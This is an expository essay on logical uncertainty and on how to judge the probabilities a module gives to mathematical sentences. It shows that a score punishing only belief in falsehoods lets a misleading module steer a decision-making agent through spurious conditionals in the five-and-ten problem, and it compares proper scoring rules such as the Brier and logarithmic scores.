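# How to judge probabilities assigned to logical statements, and why punishing belief in false ones is not enough

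## What does it mean to give a mathematical statement a probability?

The definition of π fixes the digit in its 10^100th decimal place, and the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove which digit it is. Nobody knows the answer, because nobody has the computing power to get that far. Someone who had to bet on it would still put the odds at roughly one in ten for each digit. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out how strange this is. The digits of π are not random, and mathematicians have not even proved that all ten appear equally often in the long run. The bettor can rely only on how the digits computed so far look. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that has done much of the recent work on the subject, gives the same basis for the figure. It says in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* that a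 reasoner should answer roughly 10% after observing, without having proved, that the digits tend to be evenly spread.

The bettor's condition is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because a coin toss we did not see determined the input, in which case we can find out only by looking at the coin. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we have not done the calculation. We can then find the answer by reasoning alone.

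Mathematicians have views about how likely the Riemann hypothesis is to be true, and they also estimate probabilities for simpler questions. Yuan gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. By the prime number theorem, a reasonable estimate of the probability that N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for N near 10^100. If the last digit shows that N is odd, the estimate doubles to about 1 in 115. The change comes from a little arithmetic, not new information about the outside world, and further arithmetic will keep changing the estimate until it reaches 0 or 1.

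### Sentences, theories and proofs

The probabilities discussed here attach to sentences. A sentence is a statement in a fixed formal language that is true or false in the intended interpretation. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, adding one, plus, times and equals, and for the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if… then", "for every" and "there is". Its intended interpretation is the ordinary whole numbers. "3 + 4 = 7" is a sentence, and so is "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". Claims about computer programs can also be expressed as sentences of arithmetic, because a program can be coded as a number. So can a claim about a digit of π, since a program can compute that digit.

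A theory is a set of sentences taken as axioms. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms give the rules for adding one, for addition and for multiplication, along with the principle of induction (if a property holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for every number). A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues count the laws of logic among the axioms, so they need only one rule for deriving new sentences, modus ponens, which lets one infer Y from X and "if X then Y".

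Logicians call a sentence undecidable in a theory if it has neither a proof nor a disproof from that theory. Kurt Gödel showed that the sentence expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, so long as the axioms are true of the whole numbers. Statements about the 10^100th digit of π, by contrast, are decidable, because a known program computes the digit and stops, and a proof from the Peano axioms can follow the program step by step. Someone betting on the digit is uncertain only because they lack the time to compute it.

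### What the laws of probability demand

A probability function, in the loose sense that will be useful here, is any rule P that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. Nothing in that forces the numbers to fit together. P is coherent if it also meets three conditions, which Yuan states in nearly this form, with φ and ψ standing for any sentences:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a tautology, a sentence that logic alone makes true, such as "it is a 7 or it is not a 7".
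- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- If φ and ψ are equivalent, meaning that each follows from the other by logic alone, then P(φ) = P(ψ).

Other rules follow from these. Putting a tautology in place of φ in the splitting rule gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. A sentence also never gets a higher probability than anything it entails. A well-known argument for coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent bettor a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together lose the bettor money whatever happens.

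Any theorem φ of Peano arithmetic has a finite proof, which uses only finitely many axioms. Let A be the sentence that joins those axioms with "and". A coherent reasoner who is certain of every axiom also gives A probability 1.

1. Since φ follows from A, the sentences "A" and "A and φ" are equivalent, so P(A and φ) = P(A) = 1.
2. By the splitting rule, P(φ) = P(φ and A) + P(φ and not A).
3. The first term on the right is already 1, so P(φ) = 1.

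Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner is certain of every consequence of what it is certain of. The argument holds however long the proof of φ is, and whether or not anyone has found it. If the far digit of π is a 7, a coherent reasoner gives "it is a 7" probability 1 and "it is a 3" probability 0. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the right digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

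The bettor's ten probabilities of one tenth are consistent with each other and add up to 1, but they conflict with the axioms. Suppose we could write out the whole computation of the digit and ask the bettor for the probability of each line. The early lines would get probability 1 and the last line would get 0.1, so at some point the bettor would be certain of some lines but less than certain of a line that follows directly from them.

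Being slightly unsure of the axioms doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a theorem, first proved by Patrick Suppes, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If a proof draws on twenty axioms and the reasoner gives each of them 0.999, the statement it proves must get at least 0.98. To give the true statement about the far digit a probability of only one in ten, a reasoner would have to seriously doubt the axioms of arithmetic.

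Coherence leaves room for some doubt about mathematics. Yuan cites a result, which he believes is Haim Gaifman's, that a coherent function giving a theory's axioms probability 1 is equivalent to a probability distribution over the theory's models, the structures in which all its axioms hold. An undecidable sentence is true in some models and false in others, so a coherent reasoner may give the consistency of Peano arithmetic a probability of 0.9 or 0.6. But theorems hold in every model, so the reasoner must give them probability 1, including those that state the digits of π. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so nobody could build this reasoner.

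So the one-in-ten bet violates the usual standard, though it is surely the sensible bet to make. The Dutch book argument supports the standard less than it seems to. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that the bookmaker can win by knowing just one logical fact that the bettor does not. A bettor with an hour to think cannot guard against that, so several writers have looked for weaker forms of coherence.

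An uncomputed digit differs from the contents of a closed box because nine of the ten possible digits contradict the bettor's own axioms, while anything that might be in the box is compatible with everything the bettor accepts. Some people treat the two alike, since in both cases there is a fact of the matter and one bets without having looked. They have a point about practice, and *Embedded Agency* remarks that human mathematicians seem to have no more trouble with this kind of uncertainty than with any other. But under the coherence conditions the nine wrong digits must get probability zero, so someone who holds this view still needs a standard that a reasoner could meet before working out all the consequences of its axioms.

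### "If… then" is not conditional probability

In formal languages, "if X then Y" is the material conditional, which means "not X, or Y". It is false only when X is true and Y is false, so its probability under a coherent function is 1 − P(X and not Y). The conditional probability of Y given X is instead P(X and Y) / P(X), the share of X's probability that falls on cases where Y is also true. Either number might be taken as an answer to the English question "how likely is Y, if X?"

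Let X be "the 10^100th digit of π and the one after it are both 7", and let Y be "the first of those two digits is even". A bettor who treats the two digits as independent gives X a probability of 0.01. Given X, the first digit is a 7, which is odd, so the probability of Y given X is 0. Within this small group of sentences the bettor can be perfectly coherent:

| Case | Probability | "If X then Y" | "If X then not Y" |
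|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | true | false |
| X and not Y | 0.01 | false | true |
| not X, and Y | 0.50 | true | true |
| not X, and not Y | 0.49 | true | true |

The bettor is right to give "if both digits are 7, the first of them is even" a probability of 0.99, because a material conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Here that happens only if both digits are 7, which has probability 0.01. The conditional probability that the first digit is even, given that both are 7, is still zero. The bettor gives "if both digits are 7, the first of them is odd" a probability of 1.

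A little algebra gives the general rule:

P(if X then Y) = 1 − P(X) × (1 − P(Y given X))

The material conditional therefore has at least the probability of Y given X, and the excess is (1 − P(X)) × (1 − P(Y given X)). The excess is zero if X is certain, or if Y is certain given X. Otherwise it grows as X becomes less likely, whatever Y is about. When P(X) = 0, the material conditional has probability 1, but the ratio is undefined because it divides by zero. The ratio is still the usual definition of conditional probability, though the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions some systems of probability logic that take conditional probability as basic to avoid this problem.

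### What a module is for

A reasoner that cannot wait for proofs needs a logical-uncertainty module to supply probabilities in the meantime. Some of its uses are ordinary. For example, a program searching for a hundred-digit prime can budget its time better using the estimate that about one in 115 odd candidates is prime.

Other uses depend more on the numbers. Suppose a program takes no input, contains a copy of an agent's code, and computes the agent's payoff. Logic fixes its output, just as it fixes a digit of π, and the agent affects the output only in the sense that it depends on what the agent's code does. An agent with unlimited time could search for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u", and take the action with the best proved payoff. A commenter in the discussion of *where does uncertainty come from*, on the online forum LessWrong, suggested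 using betting odds instead of proofs. The agent would find the maximal odds at which it would bet on each statement and treat the resulting numbers as probabilities. It would then choose the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum, over the possible payoffs u, of u times the probability that the payoff is u given action a. The proof search uses material conditionals, while this sum uses conditional probabilities. The probability of a material conditional can differ greatly from the corresponding conditional probability when the agent is unlikely to take the action.

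How a module should compute its probabilities is a separate question from how anyone should judge them. The estimate of 1 in 230 for a large number being prime comes from a rather good method of computing. We can ask whether 1 in 230 is a better answer than 1 in 2, and by what measure, regardless of how either figure was computed. Yuan first asks what criteria would make an assignment of probabilities reasonable, and only then how hard it is to find an assignment that meets them. The question of how to judge probabilities may be the less settled one. Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle is that nobody is clear what would count as a satisfactory solution. Their own answer, the logical inductor, is primarily a criterion, and they then supply an algorithm that meets it.

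How to act on the probabilities is a separate question. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), a conference presentation, objects that none of the existing proposals for reasoners with limited powers includes a decision theory to show how the agent might use its modified probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm makes no decisions, not even about which sentences deserve more thought.

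A comment in another LessWrong discussion, *approaching logical probability*, argues against separating judgement from action. On this view, any correct definition of these probabilities must depend on what the agent will do with them, because the agent's decisions control some of the logical facts in question. The digits of π are the same whatever anyone bets, so the problem doesn't arise there. But a decision procedure needs its module to assign probabilities to sentences about what the agent's own code will output, and those outputs depend on the agent's decisions.

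## What goes wrong when a score punishes only belief in false statements?

The most obvious way to judge a module is to add up how much probability it gives to things that are false. To do this, put all the sentences of the language in a list and give each one a positive weight, for example 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the one after that and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. The falsity score of a probability function P is then

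F(P) = the sum of w(φ) × P(φ) over all false sentences φ

where w(φ) is the weight of φ. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The weights are needed because the language has infinitely many false sentences, and without them the total could be infinite. Someone who cares mostly about certain sentences, such as those about an agent's payoff, can move them to the front of the list. Computing the score takes a judge who knows which sentences are false, so for now imagine a judge who knows all of arithmetic.

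If you draw a sentence φ at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then accept it with probability P(φ), F(P) is the chance that you accept something false.

This score has some merits. Logicians call a theory sound if everything it proves is true. If a module spends an hour looking for proofs from sound axioms, then gives 1 to each sentence it proves and 0 to everything else, its falsity score is 0. A perfect score is therefore a numerical version of soundness. The score also doesn't penalize a module for failing to find a hard proof in time, because true sentences don't appear in the sum.

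Logic gives a further reason to punish belief in false statements. Once someone accepts a sentence that contradicts the axioms, every other sentence follows, a rule logicians call the principle of explosion. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on the LessWrong forum, uses this rule to argue that assigning a probability of 0.5 to a false claim about a digit of π leads to absurd bets, and it attributes the problem to giving false statements any probability above zero. If that is right, a module should put as little probability as possible on falsehoods, and F measures how well it does this.

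### The function that gives everything 0

If a score punishes only belief in false statements, a function that assigns probability 0 to every statement gets a perfect score, even though it assigns 0 to true statements such as "1 + 1 = 2".

The same defect affects every other function to a lesser degree. If you halve all the probabilities a module assigns, you halve its falsity score, so anyone can improve the score by lowering every probability, without learning any mathematics.

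A score that punishes only belief in false statements can penalize sensible probabilities almost as much as certainty in a wrong answer. Suppose the ten sentences "the 10^100th digit of π is 0", "the 10^100th digit of π is 1" and so on have the same weight w. Someone who gives each sentence probability 0.1 has put 0.1 on each of nine false sentences, for a total penalty of 0.9w. Someone who is certain of one wrong digit gets a penalty of w. Someone who gives all ten sentences probability 0 gets no penalty, though one of them must be true.

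A function gets a perfect score exactly when it gives 0 to every false sentence, whatever numbers it gives to the true ones. The all-zero function therefore scores perfectly, though its user will soon notice that it never endorses anything. A score that also rewarded probability on true sentences would expose it immediately. We could also exclude it by, for example, requiring the module to give a probability above 0.9 to at least one sentence of the form "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is u" for every action open to the agent. But an adversary who writes the module can meet this requirement, keep the falsity score at exactly 0, and still make the agent choose badly.

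### A hostile module and a choice between five and ten dollars

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where all that matters is how much money it gets. A program A() returns 5 or 10, and another program U() returns A()'s output as the payoff, so the agent should take the ten. The agent in that paper searches for proofs about what each action would bring, but here it will consult a module's probabilities instead, as follows. The symbol "→" stands for the material conditional.

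1. For each action a, look up the probabilities of "A()=a → U()=0", "A()=a → U()=5" and "A()=a → U()=10".
2. Take the payoff in the most probable of these three sentences as the estimate for action a.
3. Return the action with the higher estimate.

This is a reasonable way to use the module. If the module assigned probability 1 to the true statement about each action and no probability to any other statement, the agent would take the ten.

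Suppose an adversary writes the module. It gives 0.99 to "A()=5 → U()=5" and "A()=10 → U()=0", 0.01 to "A()=10 → U()=10", and 0 to every other sentence. An honest author's module gives 0.99 to "A()=5 → U()=5" and "A()=10 → U()=10", and 0 to every other sentence. The table shows the probabilities each module assigns and which of the six conditionals are true after the agent acts on that module's output.

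| Action conditional | Hostile module | Truth when the agent takes 5 | Honest module | Truth when the agent takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A()=5 → U()=0 | 0 | false | 0 | true |
| A()=5 → U()=5 | 0.99 | true | 0.99 | true |
| A()=5 → U()=10 | 0 | false | 0 | true |
| A()=10 → U()=0 | 0.99 | true | 0 | false |
| A()=10 → U()=5 | 0 | true | 0 | false |
| A()=10 → U()=10 | 0.01 | true | 0.99 | true |

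With the hostile module, the agent estimates 5 for taking the five and 0 for taking the ten, so it takes the five. The three sentences to which the module gives any probability are then all true, so its falsity score is 0. With the honest module, the agent estimates 5 and 10, so it takes the ten, and again no false sentence has any probability. The judge gives both modules a perfect score, although the hostile one cost its user five dollars.

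Inspecting the hostile module more closely wouldn't help the judge find falsehoods, because every sentence the module rates above one half is true. The adversary could also make the module look more respectable by having it give probability 1 to a few thousand textbook theorems, and the score would still be 0.

The agent's code can consult a module that contains sentences about that same code, though this looks circular, because a standard trick called quining gives a program access to its own source code. *Embedded Agency* uses the same trick to let its agent and its payoff program refer to each other. The hostile module is only a table with three entries. The agent's choice depends on six probabilities, so the adversary can work out what the agent will do, and therefore which conditionals will be true, before releasing the module.

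### True only because the agent relied on it

"A()=10 → U()=0" is true, even though the payoff program returns whatever the agent returns and an agent that took the ten would get 10. A material conditional is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten because the module gave this conditional a probability of 0.99. An action conditional that is true only because the agent doesn't take the action is called a spurious conditional.

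Suppose the module still assigns 0.99 to "A()=5 → U()=5", but raises "A()=10 → U()=10" to 0.5 and assigns probability q to the misleading conditional "A()=10 → U()=0". If q is 0.4, the agent's estimate for taking the ten is still 10, so it takes the ten. The misleading conditional is then false, and the penalty is 0.4 times the conditional's weight. At q = 0.49, the penalty is slightly larger. But once q rises above 0.5, the agent's estimate for the ten drops to 0 and it takes the five. This makes the misleading conditional true, so the penalty is zero for every q from there up to 1. An adversary whose module scores badly because it is slightly misleading can therefore improve the score by making the module more misleading.

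When a statement is about a digit of π, the judge compares everyone's probabilities with the same fact. In the five-and-ten case, each module's probabilities influence whether the agent takes the five or the ten, so they help determine the facts used to judge them. The judge compares the hostile module's probabilities with the facts about an agent that took the five, and the honest module's with the facts about an agent that took the ten.

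Experience won't correct the error either. The agent expected five dollars and received five dollars. However often it faces the same choice, its prediction will come true and it will get no evidence about taking the ten. *Embedded Agency* describes the general pattern, in which an agent avoids an action because of spurious reasoning that the action is poor, and so may never get the feedback that would have corrected that reasoning.

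The same outcome can occur without an adversary writing the probability module. *Embedded Agency* uses Löb's theorem to show that its proof-searching agent, given enough time, finds a proof of the misleading conditional and takes the $5. Imagining an adversary is a convenient way to find what a score fails to rule out. If the worst module with a perfect score is very bad, then a perfect score is no reason to trust a module.

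*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a LessWrong post about reasoning under logical uncertainty, separates good conditionals from bad ones by calling some natural and others spurious. When an agent doesn't take an action, there is a natural proof of the payoff it would have brought. There are also many spurious proofs, which simulate the agent, find that it doesn't take the action, and then derive any payoff at all. Both kinds of proof end in true conditionals. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, asks which of two conditionals with the same false first part is "more true". Both are true, so the commenter suggests preferring the one with the shorter proof, but the falsity score doesn't take proof length into account.

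Spurious conditionals do harm when they make a better action look worse than the one the agent takes. Others are harmless. *Embedded Agency* imagines a person who takes the ten dollars and, when asked what would have happened had they taken the five, answers that they would have to be blind. The prediction is absurd, but the person still has the ten dollars. Similarly, a module could give 0.99 to "A()=5 → U()=0" alongside "A()=10 → U()=10", and the agent would still make the right choice. The falsity score does not distinguish harmful spurious conditionals from harmless ones.

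### How far the adversary can steer

Suppose the agent has n actions instead of two, and that action j would pay v(j) dollars. The adversary picks the action it wants, call it k, and writes the module like this:

- Give 0.99 to "A()=k → U()=v(k)", which states the real payoff of action k.
- For every other action j, give 0.99 to "A()=j → U()=m", where m is some amount below v(k).
- Give 0 to every other sentence.

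The agent estimates v(k) for action k and less for every other action, so it takes action k. The conditional about action k is then true because its payoff is correct, and the conditionals about the other actions are true because the agent doesn't take them. So the falsity score is 0. Since k was arbitrary, each of the n actions, including the worst, has a module with a perfect score that leads the agent to take it.

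Suppose the agent must open one of four boxes, which contain $1, $20, $50 and $100. To make the agent open the $1 box, the adversary has the module predict that each of the other boxes would pay $0. The agent then gets $99 less than it would from the best choice. To make the agent open the $20 box, the adversary could have the module predict $0 for each of the others, or $19 if that seems less suspicious.

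The adversary cannot exaggerate the payoff of the box the agent is going to open. If the module gives 0.99 to "if the agent opens the $1 box, the payoff is $1,000", and the agent opens that box, the sentence is false and the penalty is 0.99 times the sentence's weight. The adversary can therefore mislead the agent only by understating the payoffs of boxes that stay closed. It also needs an amount lower than v(k) that the agent considers. If the agent considers only amounts of $1 or more, the adversary can at best make the other boxes look equal to the $1 box, and the outcome then depends on how the agent breaks ties. The adversary can still get the agent to open the $20 box.

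These limits do little to protect the agent, which can lose nearly the whole difference between its best and worst options. They also make the agent's payoff exactly what it expected, so the trick is harder to notice.

The misleading module is also easier to write than the honest one. The honest author has to find out what is in all four boxes, while the adversary needs to know only what is in the box it wants opened. The author doesn't have to be hostile, either. A lazy programmer could write a module that investigates one box, reports its contents correctly, and gives 0.99 to a payoff of $0 for every other box. The agent opens the box that the module investigated, all the conditionals about the other boxes come out true, and the module scores perfectly. Someone who searched for modules with good falsity scores and kept the first one they found might well find one like this before an honest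 one.

### Conditional probabilities don't rescue the score

One could reply that the agent is at fault for relying on material conditionals, and that it should instead calculate the expected payoff of each action from conditional probabilities.

But if the agent takes the five, "A()=10" is false, and a module with a perfect falsity score must give it probability 0. The module must also give probability 0 to "A()=10 and U()=u", which is false too, so the agent has to divide 0 by 0. With a perfect falsity score, the calculation breaks down in this way for every action the agent doesn't take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses this difficulty for an agent that conditions on facts about its own output. It calls the obvious workarounds unsatisfactory and says there may be no satisfactory method for reasoning about what would follow from such a contradictory statement.

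We could relax the standard and accept modules whose score is merely close to 0. The ratios are then defined, but the adversary can still set them as it likes. Suppose it gives 0.999 to "A()=5 and U()=5" and 0.001 to "A()=10 and U()=0", and 0 to every other combination of action and payoff. Then:

- P(A()=10) = 0.001, and all of it falls on a payoff of 0, so the expected payoff of taking the ten is 0.
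- P(A()=5) = 0.999, and all of it falls on a payoff of 5, so the expected payoff of taking the five is 5.

The agent takes the five. If the module gives no false sentence a probability above 0.001, its falsity score is at most 0.001, because the weights add up to 1. An honest module that gives 0.999 to "A()=10 and U()=10" and 0.001 to "A()=5 and U()=5" is guaranteed no better bound. If 0.001 seems too high, the adversary can use a billionth instead, because the agent's choice depends only on the ratio of the probabilities.

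*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the closest published analogue of this trick. It considers an agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, a sequence of probability functions that behave like market prices and that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit. In the post's example, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends all of it on conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition is false. The trader bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes the five, but its bets on what happens if the agent takes the ten make the ten look worse. The agent therefore takes the five, which voids the bets about the ten. The trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

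Here the adversary is a trader placing bets, and its punishment would be losing money rather than getting a bad score, but it escapes for the same reason. A commenter asks whether adding other traders who keep every action's probability above some small minimum could bankrupt it. The reply is that a trader loses nothing on a void contract, however likely the market thought the contract's condition was. The trader would lose money only if the agent sometimes actually took the ten.

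Commenters on the post are fairly cautious about how seriously to take such a case. One says that a logical inductor will take the ten in this particular problem if its probabilities respect basic logical relations between sentences and it gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved. For this commenter, the five-and-ten problem is an illustration, and the real concern is payoffs that are too complicated to prove anything about in the time available. Another explains that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so theorists often have to consider the worst case, in which an adversarial trader has enough wealth. That commenter expects worst cases to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but concedes that the question is difficult. The worst case is still enough for judging a score, because it shows that a module can get a near-perfect falsity score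 and still give its user bad advice.

### The same trick with a digit of π

The same problem can arise without an agent or a self-fulfilling prediction. Let D be the sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is even", and suppose the digit is odd. A user who can't compute the digit would reasonably give D a probability of 0.5. Let G be an unrelated true sentence that the user cares about, such as "N is prime", where N is a particular 300-digit number that the user hasn't been able to test.

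Since D is false, "if D then not G" is true. An adversary who has somehow computed the digit can have the module give this conditional 0.99 at no cost. If the user accepts both numbers and wants to be coherent, then:

1. The conditional is false only when D and G are both true, so P(D and G) = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.
2. By the splitting rule, P(D and not G) = P(D) − P(D and G) = 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49.
3. "D and not G" entails "not G", so P(not G) is at least 0.49.

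The user must now think there is at least a 49% chance that the number is composite. Nobody has found a factor, and the far digit of π has nothing to do with whether the number is prime. In general, coherence requires that

P(not G) ≥ P(D) + P(if D then not G) − 1

so the conclusion gets more probability as either of the inputs goes up.

An honest module would give the conditional a lower probability. Suppose its author thinks the number is 90% likely to be prime and treats the digit as irrelevant. Then P(D and G) is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so "if D then not G" should get 0.55. The inequality then requires only that P(not G) be at least 0.05, which is consistent with the author's 10%. Raising the conditional from 0.55 to 0.99 misleads the user but doesn't change the falsity score. On the two sentences the user took from the module, both modules get a penalty of 0.5 times the weight of D and none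 for the conditional.

Since "not G" is false, the falsity score would penalize a module that openly gave it 0.49. The adversary can avoid this penalty by having the module give "not G" a probability of 0 and leaving the user to infer the 0.49. That makes the module incoherent, but the score doesn't penalize incoherence. The hostile module in the five-and-ten case is also incoherent, since it gives 0.01 to "A()=10 → U()=10" and 0 to its negation. Alternatively, the adversary can pick a G so far down the list that its negation has almost no weight.

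The digit case is harder for the adversary in one respect, because it has to know that the digit is odd, which the user doesn't know. If it guesses, it has an even chance of assigning 0.99 to a conditional whose first part is true and whose second part is false. The adversary in the five-and-ten case doesn't need extra knowledge, because its module makes the first part of the misleading conditional false.

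In both cases, however, the user could have avoided being misled if the module had also given a high probability to the other true conditional. "If D then G" is true for the same reason as "if D then not G". Suppose the module gave 0.99 to both. Then P(D and G) and P(D and not G) would each be 0.01, so P(D) would have to be 0.02. A coherent user would conclude that the digit is almost certainly odd, and would have no reason to change their mind about the prime. Likewise, "A()=10 → U()=0" and "A()=10 → U()=10" together imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, so neither is a reason to avoid it. The adversary misleads people by reporting one true conditional confidently and giving the other a lower probability, which a score that counts only false sentences doesn't penalize.

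### The argument for winning a billion dollars

The wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* gives a more dramatic example of the same inference. Suppose someone offers you a bet on whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of π is odd, and you assign probability 0.5 to each of odd and even. Let Q be whichever of the statements "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" is false. Because a false statement implies anything, Q implies that you will win a billion dollars. You gave Q a probability of 0.5, so by this reasoning you should be willing to pay at least half a billion dollars for the bet.

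The entry is right that this is absurd. The mistake is to be certain that Q implies you will win a billion dollars while also thinking Q may well be true. The 0.5 is fine, though the entry treats it as the problem.

Let W be "you win a billion dollars". The inequality from the digit case requires P(W) to be at least P(Q) + P(if Q then W) − 1. If P(Q) is 0.5 and P(if Q then W) is 1, then P(W) must be at least 0.5. The arithmetic is sound, so we have to ask how anyone could assign both of those probabilities at once, which depends on what Q means.

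Q might be an ordinary claim about the digit, such as "it is even". You give that claim a probability of 0.5, but you don't know that it is false, so you can't be certain that it implies everything. If you think there is no real prospect of a billion dollars, the conditional "if the digit is even, you win a billion dollars" is true only if the digit is odd, so it should get a probability of about 0.5. The inequality then requires P(W) to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 1, which is 0.

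Or Q might be the description itself, "the digit has the parity that it does not have". This is a contradiction, so it implies everything, and you can be certain of the conditional. But its probability is 0, so P(W) must be at least 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as before. The argument uses the letter Q for two different statements, taking its 0.5 from the claim that the digit is even and its certainty about the conditional from the contradiction.

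A careful bettor who relies on their own reasoning will not make this mistake, since being sure of the conditional would require knowing the digit. But a bettor who relies on somebody else's module can end up with the same two probabilities through no fault of their own. Suppose the module's author has computed the digit and found it odd. The module can still assign 0.5 to "the digit is even" and 0.99 to "if the digit is even, you win a billion dollars", which is true because the digit is odd. To be coherent, the bettor must then put the chance of winning a billion dollars at 49% or more. Of the module's two probabilities, the falsity score penalizes only the 0.5, which was the reasonable one.

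## Does rewarding true statements as well repair the score?

An obvious repair is to charge a module for doubting true sentences as well as for believing false ones. Let x be the probability the module gives a sentence, and let t be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list three penalties that do this:

- The absolute penalty is |t − x|, the distance between the probability and the truth.
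- The Brier score is (t − x)², the square of that distance.
- The logarithmic score is −ln x if the sentence is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

As with the falsity score, the judge multiplies each sentence's penalty by its weight and adds up the results, and lower is better.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the squared penalty in 1950 because weather forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit the statistic their employers used to rate them. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, gives the example of a forecaster who must name a single temperature. The best answer was the most probable temperature if the office counted exact hits, the median if it averaged the sizes of the errors, and the mean if it averaged the squared errors.

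Take the ten sentences about the 10^100th digit of π again, each with weight w. The penalties, in multiples of w, are:

| Probabilities given to the ten digits | Falsity | Absolute | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.1 for every digit | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.25 |
| 1 for a wrong digit, 0 for the rest | 1 | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| 1 for the right digit, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

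Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the all-zero function now does worse than the sensible bettor, and halving every probability no longer improves every module's score. Both scores also penalize low confidence in provable truths. A module that gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of 0.98w under the Brier score and 4.6w under the logarithmic score. But a module that runs out of time before finding a hard proof, and answers 0.5, now receives a Brier penalty of 0.25w for a true sentence that used to carry no penalty.

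The new scores also penalize an author who reports one true conditional and withholds the others, but honest authors do this too and are penalized for it. On the six action conditionals in the five-and-ten problem, the hostile module's Brier penalty is 1.98w, because it gives 0.01 and 0 to two conditionals that are true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. The honest module's penalty is 2.00w, because it gives 0 to two such conditionals about the five. Either author could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by giving 0.99 to every conditional about the action the agent doesn't take, but the agent would then have three equally probable payoffs for that action and no way to choose between them. So it makes sense to stop scoring material conditionals and turn to coherent functions, from which the agent can compute conditional probabilities.

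### Why an honest report does best

Suppose you think a sentence has probability p, and you report x. Your expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

as you can check by multiplying out both sides. Your report has no effect on p(1 − p), so you do best by making (x − p)² zero, which means reporting x = p. Any other report has a higher expected penalty. A score with this property is called strictly proper. The logarithmic score has it too, since the derivative of −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x) is zero only at x = p.

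The absolute penalty does not have this property. Its expected value is p + x(1 − 2p), which rises with x whenever p is below one half, so someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the digit is 7 minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0. Doing this for all ten digits gives the all-zero function again, which has a penalty of 1 in the table, compared with 1.8 for the honest bettor. So a score that penalizes doubt about true sentences can still encourage people to doubt them.

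Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* gives a similar example with a light that flashes red, blue or green. A player divides a dollar of play money among the colours and wins real money equal to the stake on the colour that flashes. If red comes up six times in ten and the others twice each, dividing the dollar in those proportions earns 44 cents a round on average, while putting all of it on red earns 60. Yudkowsky prefers the logarithmic score to the Brier score because its totals don't depend on how the predictions are divided. A bettor who gives 0.1 to "the first digit is 7" and 0.1 to "the next digit is 7, given that the first is" gives 0.01 to "both are 7". If both are 7, −ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 = −ln 0.01, so the total is the same whether the judge scores two predictions or one.

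*Logical Uncertainty* objects that assigning 0.5 to "the googolth digit of π is odd" may put probability on a falsehood. It may, but under a strictly proper score, someone who has no idea about the digit expects to do worse by reporting any other probability.

Rewarding true statements as well does not solve the five-and-ten problem. The proof keeps p fixed while x varies, which is fine for a digit of π. But when the agent acts on the module's probabilities, changing x can change which sentences are true, so the honest report is no longer guaranteed to get the best score.

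### Where the last one percent goes

In the five-and-ten problem, there are six sentences of the form "A()=a and U()=u", where a is 5 or 10 and u is 0, 5 or 10. Each gets the same weight w. The agent now computes each action's expected payoff from conditional probabilities and takes the action with the higher expected payoff.

Here are three coherent functions. They give 0 to the combinations not shown, and the penalties are again in multiples of w.

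| Function | A()=5 and U()=5 | A()=10 and U()=0 | A()=10 and U()=10 | Action it recommends | Brier penalty if the agent takes the five | Brier penalty if the agent follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
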